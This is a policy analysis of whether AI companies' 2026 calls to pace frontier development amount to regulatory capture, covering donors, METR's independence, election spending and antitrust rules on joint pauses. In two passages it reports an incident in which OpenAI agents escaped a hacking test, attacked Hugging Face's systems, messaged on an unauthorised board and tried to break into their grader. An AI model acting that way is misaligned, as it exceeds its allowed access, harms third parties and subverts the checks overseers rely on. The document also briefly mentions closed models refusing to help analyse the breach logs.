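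### Two letters in one week

The largest companies disagree about open-weight models, which limit the prices that all of them can charge. If they were lobbying together for protection, they should at least agree on this issue. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, argues that open weights strengthen competition and asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. It acknowledges that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but warns that relying on a few closed models would create a small number of points of failure.

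Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network also signed at the start. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. The list later grew to more than 200 organisations. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei has argued that increasingly capable open models are dangerous because a developer cannot withdraw or update them.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's position on open weights is fairly predictable from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models. Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls, so restricting open weights would remove some of its cheapest competition. But there are also honest arguments on both sides. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July,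 commercial closed models refused to help analyse the logs, so Hugging Face had to use open models.

OpenAI signed both letters, which suggests that signing required little sacrifice. Neither letter set a threshold or asked the company to change a product. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg told the *New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web.

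Calls for openness deserve the same scrutiny as calls for a slowdown. Nvidia publicly argues for competition, which would also help it sell more chips, and Anthropic publicly argues for caution, which would also favour closed models. This overlap with commercial interests does not show that either argument is wrong.

### How often do companies lobby to keep competitors out?

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 were more worried about weak rules than about companies using AI policy to affect competition. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on competition, and two of those experts doubted that companies were using policy this way. One thought AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to be worrying about barriers to entry. An economist thought regulation would add little to those barriers when training a model cost a billion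 dollars.

The economist's argument still applies. The other argument is out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic now have large revenues to protect. The study's interview evidence is also limited, because the researchers chose experts partly for convenience and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They therefore gathered outsiders' impressions of what companies do in private. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point, though many worried about the industry's influence.

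Besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy, the experts mentioned influence through academic research (ten experts) and companies' control over information (nine). One said companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Another said companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win its race with China. These are mostly techniques for avoiding rules, and the experts gave few examples of companies asking for strict ones.

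*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, lists 27 mechanisms that could help companies capture regulation, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws. The study found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, it also found an argument that justified the companies' conduct. The most common argument, in 16 percent of all the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. The study grouped the arguments into 11 types, none of which was about catastrophic risk.

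That is striking because some of the articles covered the period around the Bletchley summit, when warnings of extinction were prominent. If companies had commonly used those warnings to obtain favourable rules, the coders should have found some evidence of it. They could have recorded it, because the form let them describe the arguments in their own words.

The study's figures are less reliable than they look, though. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which removes mistakes but does not show that another team would reach the same totals. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles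 they found through a systematic search.

Birhane and colleagues describe their work as descriptive, and it cannot show that any of these mechanisms changed a law. Their list is also weighted towards ways of resisting or evading regulation. It includes playing down the risks of AI but not exaggerating them, so they might not have counted a company's request for a strict rule as an example of capture. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, well before the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. To test the charge against Anthropic and OpenAI's current behaviour, researchers would need to repeat the exercise on coverage from the second half of 2026, with a category for companies that ask for rules their competitors would find harder to obey.

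## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and do the funders profit from it?

A few wealthy donors pay for much of the research and campaigning on AI safety. Two of the best known, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic, and some critics conclude from this that the movement works for the company. Moskovitz says he will not profit personally, but his foundation would have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rose. Companies and investors on both sides of the regulation debate spent more than $100 million on the 2026 elections.

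### The donors

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) then put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts total giving at $7 billion by September 2026, most of it from the couple's fortune, and expects about $2 billion in all of 2026.

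Much of this money goes to global health and animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the organisation's grants for technical AI safety research at about $50 million in 2024. Opponents cite far larger figures. Bull Moose Project's *New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists* claims that supposed AI safety groups have spent $6 billion on Democrats and left-wing causes. That is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has given to all causes combined, so it can't be used to estimate spending on AI.

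The table lists some of the larger grants connected with AI policy and safety. The Redwood figure comes from Smith, and the others come from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation.

| Recipient | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
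| The same think tank | $42 million | 2021 |
| First group of Horizon policy fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | $36 million | November 2025 |

The first two grants came before Anthropic existed, so Open Philanthropy can't have become interested in AI in order to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

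Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Most of the institute's endowment came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. The gift did not come with a stake in an AI company.

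### What the funders own

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. (A column in Townhall gives Moskovitz the leading role. Its author, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of it.)

In 2023 Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Forbes reported that the couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later estimated it at no more than 0.8 percent of the company. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation".

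This removes most of the personal motive but leaves an institutional one. At Forbes's upper estimate of the stake, a 10 percent rise in Anthropic's value would add about $770 million to the money available for philanthropy, more than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the shares did not go to Coefficient and denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

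Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that well-known AI founders can raise money without him and that he can give more when he is richer. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone so worried about AI invests in it, and says the risk of seeming to approve of Anthropic made him hesitate.

Future donors may have even closer ties to Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By May its valuation was two and a half times as high.

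A pause could raise or lower the value of Anthropic shares, so owning them doesn't determine which policy an investor should want. Olson reports that global markets dipped when four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. A funder who cared only about profit would take a risk by paying people to demand a pause.

### The fellows in Washington

Politico's investigation centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in government or at think tanks. Federal law allows this, and other organisations run similar programmes. By October 2023 Horizon had more than a dozen fellows working on AI. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal,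 who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Politico quoted Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who made both of the charges that people now make against pause calls: the distraction argument and the fear that licences would entrench a few companies. It also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had an interest.

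Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller companies.

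The fellows had access, but it is less clear that they changed anything. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and research. Offices have an obvious reason to play down such help. Still, Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a rival campaign, and Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, called licences "the wrong path".

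Some people in the network wanted licensing more than Anthropic did. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing, and that September he joined the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June because it looked like "picking winners". If the network was acting for Anthropic, it was promoting a policy that Clark had rejected.

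Funding can affect a debate even when funders give no instructions. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes a Washington researcher who would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. The researcher thought policy professionals had come to take existential risk for granted because the idea was constantly repeated.

A better test of the fellows' influence would compare congressional offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. If the offices that hosted a fellow later sponsored more bills on catastrophic risk and fewer on discrimination or fraud, the critics would have much stronger evidence.

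### Is METR independent?

METR, the evaluator that David Sacks called "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff, has stricter funding rules than an ordinary accountancy firm, whose client pays for the audit. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the gifts below half of its funding. METR does, however, receive substantial free access to the companies' models.

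In October 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Protos reports that donors committed another $71 million over six months in 2026. METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Open Philanthropy provides part of METR's funding. METR's public donor list doesn't name Open Philanthropy, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so the claim could still be true. The link to Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is better documented, because METR acknowledges support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn has therefore probably helped to fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic.

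Personal ties are harder to defend. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Some ties are to Anthropic's competitors. For example, Barnes held shares in OpenAI and in 2021 made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of them.

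Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic chose METR, and their agreement lasts eight weeks, according to Protos. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company it evaluates, even if it takes no money.

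According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this standard. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets it less clearly if The American Conservative is right that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years. That would be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, but Accenture would probably still want to keep such a large customer.

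These ties are a reason to check METR's work, but they don't show that METR has softened a finding. An evaluator without such ties could assess the same models with the same access, and anyone could compare the two reports. Olson reports that several people with Washington connections are considering starting evaluation groups, which might make such a comparison possible.

### The 2026 elections

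Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation of AI, began in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) lists Leading the Future's main donors as OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz.

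By March 2026, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that one of Public First's groups had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Of the advocacy described here, Public First's depends most directly on an AI company.

The table gives the post-election count from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two races involving Leading the Future were still undecided at the time.

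| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites a WIRED report that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries.

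Heavy spending didn't reliably win the expensive races either. Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, lost although Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First had more success with Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety laws, and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's.

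Groups that favour regulation had outspent their opponents by late June, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures from Transformer cited by Fortune (2026). The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future had raised more, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still had $31 million to spend in July. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, though its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly.

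Its donors also gave heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's contributions for the whole election at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Not all of this money was for AI policy. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees. The congressional results above exclude those state races.

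Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Still, the group may not need many loyal allies, since blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

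### Do advocates act as the companies' proxies?

In the autumn of 2026, just before Anthropic's public share offering, several safety advocates acted against the company's interests. They would have avoided this if they were working on its behalf. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. Anthropic probably had the most to lose because it employs many such people. Bengio's research nonprofit, LawZero, had started in 2025 with money from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

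In a statement released on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The centre had received Moskovitz's money, and Tallinn had co-founded Tegmark's institute. The centre and Tegmark were therefore publicly attacking a company in which Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested.

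The people behind the statement may not all have been disinterested. Its signers included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and Anthropic's competitors could benefit from the bad publicity. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised one of those competitors, xAI. The same standard should apply to this tie as to METR's personal ties.

Coefficient Giving's grantees have also criticised Anthropic. One of them is Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* accused it of "playing word games" by writing that it "cannot" make such commitments when it meant that it would not. The same issue praised Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon's demands over the use of its models, so the funding has not produced consistent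 hostility or loyalty.

Erickson's column uses funding links to portray Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as part of a campaign that would benefit the company. Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and the first three accounts to spread the resignation post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Tallinn's fund. But Coxon accused the AI industry of gambling with people's lives. No behaviour by a grantee could count against the theory if praise for Anthropic and attacks on it are both treated as evidence of a plot to help it.

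Funders could still influence the movement through the groups they turn down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Selective funding could make the movement suit Anthropic even if every organisation in it said exactly what it believed. Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons for rejecting PauseAI US, such as doubts about its tactics, and Elmore is not a neutral witness because her group was refused. But her accusation is more plausible than the claim that donors tell researchers what to write.

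A shared funder shows only that someone has an interest in the outcome. To show that the funding mattered, a critic would need evidence that the organisation would have taken a different position without the grant, and that its position changed a law or a company's market share. Agreement between a donor and a grantee is weak evidence that the grant changed the grantee's position, because donors usually fund people who already agree with them.

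Researchers could compare what organisations said about Anthropic before and after their first grant from one of its investors. To test Elmore's accusation, they would need Coefficient Giving's records of rejected applications. If the funder turned down groups that wanted to stop Anthropic but funded equally competent groups that did not, and started doing so only after Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, the accusation would be hard to dismiss.

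## Are the companies' own 2026 calls to slow down a bid for protection?

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for permission to agree with each other on how fast to develop AI, the only one of their requests that could directly shelter them from competition. Most of their other proposals would burden them at least as much as their rivals, and both companies have slowed some of their own work without waiting for a law. But the delays have been short, and a company that only wanted protection could have accepted them too.

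### Five proposals in six months

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's main offer, which was that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms and check on each other.

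Dario Amodei's own plan that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a law that took the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. An independent tester would examine every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A public agency or government-licensed private organisations could do the testing.

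In July OpenAI lost control of some of its agents. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to break into the software that was grading them.

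Amodei gave this incident, and the growing use of AI to build AI, as the reasons for the essay he published on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with standing access, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
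- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The essay says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei thought the pause calls of 2023 had "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

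Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call with the words "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, thought Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction but that the details still needed work. Sam Altman also agreed and was the only one of the three to make a commitment, promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

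The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it gave no company legal protection from its rivals.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. One speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Of the five proposals, only the institute's June essay offered a pause.

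### Could the leaders slow down by themselves?

David Sacks distrusted Anthropic long before the 2026 calls to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him accusing the company in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Still, his reply to the September essay, which Townhall (2026) reproduced, reasonably challenged the two leaders by saying that if they wanted to slow down, they didn't need anyone's permission.

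He is right about the law for a single company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, applies to agreements, and a company that decides alone to wait has not made one. Amodei did not claim otherwise, and Anthropic took the first of his three steps without asking anybody.

Anthropic replies that slowing down alone would do little good. The institute argued in June that a pause by one company would change who led without making anyone else stop to think, and that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This argument is weaker if Anthropic and OpenAI both slow down, because if they are as far ahead as Sacks believes, they could do so for months before anybody overtook them.

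But each would need some assurance that the other was slowing down too, and exchanging those assurances would be making an agreement. Sacks's post has the same problem. He told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended, but also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Taken literally, that is advice to do what the Sherman Act may forbid. Sacks also cannot promise that nobody would sue, because customers, competitors and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases.

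### Why an agreement to wait is legally risky

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Price-fixing is one, and an agreement to limit output is another, because companies that sell less between them can usually charge more. As Felstead explains, a joint pause is on its face an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as a limit on output without considering safety.

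The companies might also lose under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against an engineering association whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks frontier AI could be different, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

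The risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. The table compares versions of this scheme with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Position under antitrust law |
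|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies pay for safety research together but set their own timetables | Much safer than a joint slowdown |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| Companies agree directly to pause | High risk of being illegal *per se* |
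| Congress orders developers to stop at a set level of capability | Little risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause reliable also make it easier to challenge in court. Firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence that the companies have an agreement.

Companies can lawfully reduce the uncertainty by getting partial protection for joint research under an existing statute, or by asking the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, says such opinions often take months. The two agencies are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like them to specify in it when a court should weigh a safety pause under the rule of reason.

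Six large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, already share some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. No start-up belongs to it. If companies used the forum to agree on the pace of AI development, start-ups would have no say.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would remove much of the legal risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Schiff's office, cites Chinese laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Developers who detect such copying hesitate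 to share information about it with competitors, which the bill would allow them to do.

The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also let two or more companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their sole purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that evades human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these likely. A pause to give workers time to adjust would not qualify.

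Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. A plaintiff could then quote Amodei's September essay, in which he says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

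This burden of proof is a serious safeguard, but the bill has gaps.

- **No approval.** The companies only have to notify the Justice Department. They need not wait for an answer, and the bill sets no limit on how long a slowdown may last.
- **Secrecy.** The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so a start-up might never learn what its larger competitors had agreed.
- **No test of competition.** If the companies proved their purpose, the Attorney General could stop the agreement only by showing that it was likely to increase the security risks overall. Harm to competitors or customers would not be enough.
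- **A narrower ban than the summary suggests.** The sponsors say that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. The clause that says so covers only the sharing of information and assistance, and not agreements to slow down.

The last gap matters less for price-fixing, because companies could hardly prove that they had fixed prices exclusively for safety. It could matter more for a boycott or an agreement to divide the market, since either might take the form of a limit on who releases what.

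The proposed exemption predates the September scare. In June Representative Bob Latta offered an early version in the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have let companies exchange information to coordinate their strategies for a delay. The Senate bill goes further by covering the agreements themselves. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. So the companies did not need Jacob Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay to put the idea before Congress, although both gave it more importance. Google supports the Banks–Schiff bill, as do some groups that campaign for AI safety.

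### Would a waiver create a cartel?

Sacks thinks the companies' calls to slow down are a bid for protection, and others agree. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also fear the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Truthout's contributor, writing from the left, has a similar worry.

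If the leading companies agreed to hold back their next models, they could harm customers even without discussing prices, because customers would wait longer for improvements than they would under competition. The companies might sincerely worry about safety and still welcome the reduced competition.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking an exemption from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The combination looks odd because a law that ordered everyone to slow down would make an exemption mostly unnecessary. Amodei's explanation is that laws take time and AI is moving fast, so companies should set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This would justify an exemption that expired once Congress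 acted, but the Banks–Schiff bill has no expiry date.

Amodei also did not insist on a waiver: in a footnote to his essay, he asks for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Erick Erickson, in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), considers even the request for mediation the best evidence for Sacks's case, because he thinks it shows that Amodei knows the discussions would otherwise be illegal. It shows at least that Amodei knows they might be illegal. But companies planning an ordinary cartel don't usually ask the government to mediate their discussions. Government involvement does not guarantee competition, though, as the Civil Aeronautics Board showed.

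A narrower exemption could deal with much of this. Felstead wants joint pauses to be possible but opposes any general exemption for AI companies, and asks for conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion.

### Queues and fixed costs

In August, a month before Amodei's essay, Sacks attacked a plan for an industry standards body that would test models before release. He attributed the plan to Amodei and Hassabis and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

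His concern about delay is sound, since a long wait would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Anthropic. Amodei's June plan might shorten the wait by letting several private testers work at once, but the essay sets no deadline for a decision. Delays would still hurt the leading developers, though. They release more frontier models than anyone else, so they would be tested most often, and slow testing would delay the products that bring in most of their revenue.

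Erickson's objection that audits are a fixed cost fits the June plan badly, because models below the computing threshold would not need testing. He names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. By his figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year while Anthropic and OpenAI were losing money, so it could pay for an audit more easily than either of them. Meta has more to fear from the power to block or reverse a release than from the cost of an audit, because it cannot recall its open models.

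Donald Trump made nearly the opposite argument to Sacks's. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule could not both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them, but a strict version might bankrupt them and a lenient one might protect them. If so, the charge that they are seeking protection depends on which version they would accept.

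### The evaluators

Sacks complains that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's donors and social ties give the complaint some basis, though METR takes no money from AI companies. Sacks also objects to letting such evaluators police competitors that are not at the frontier. In his essay, Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators only at other frontier companies. If Sacks is right that there are only two frontier companies, the requirement would affect almost no other companies. If governments defined the frontier more broadly, it would also cover companies such as Meta and xAI, and the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal to them.

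Amodei names METR only as an example and compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors work for the government and can call on its powers, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to be on site.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is doing far too little, praises both companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but says they have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If so, the evaluators would be a weaker check on Anthropic than Dario Amodei's essay implied, and less useful to Anthropic against its competitors.

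In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The findings were alarming, but they supported what Amodei had been saying, so they don't show whether METR is independent.

### Would approval replace liability?

Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", the law that lets people sue over harm from a defective product. Such approval could be valuable because an AI developer might face enormous claims after a serious cyberattack. Erickson noted that the September essay did not mention liability, and argued that liability would cost Anthropic more than audits because it grows with the harm a product does.

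Amodei answered in November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger safety rules in most areas, although the draft bill Anthropic had circulated would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's record supports him on liability, since it opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from claims over mass deaths. OpenAI supported that bill, so Sacks's accusation has more force against OpenAI.

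Amodei does not think liability is enough on its own. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter it from risking a catastrophe that would cost more.

### What the companies gave up

By Sacks's test, sincere companies would slow down first. Both had already begun to do so in some ways before he wrote.

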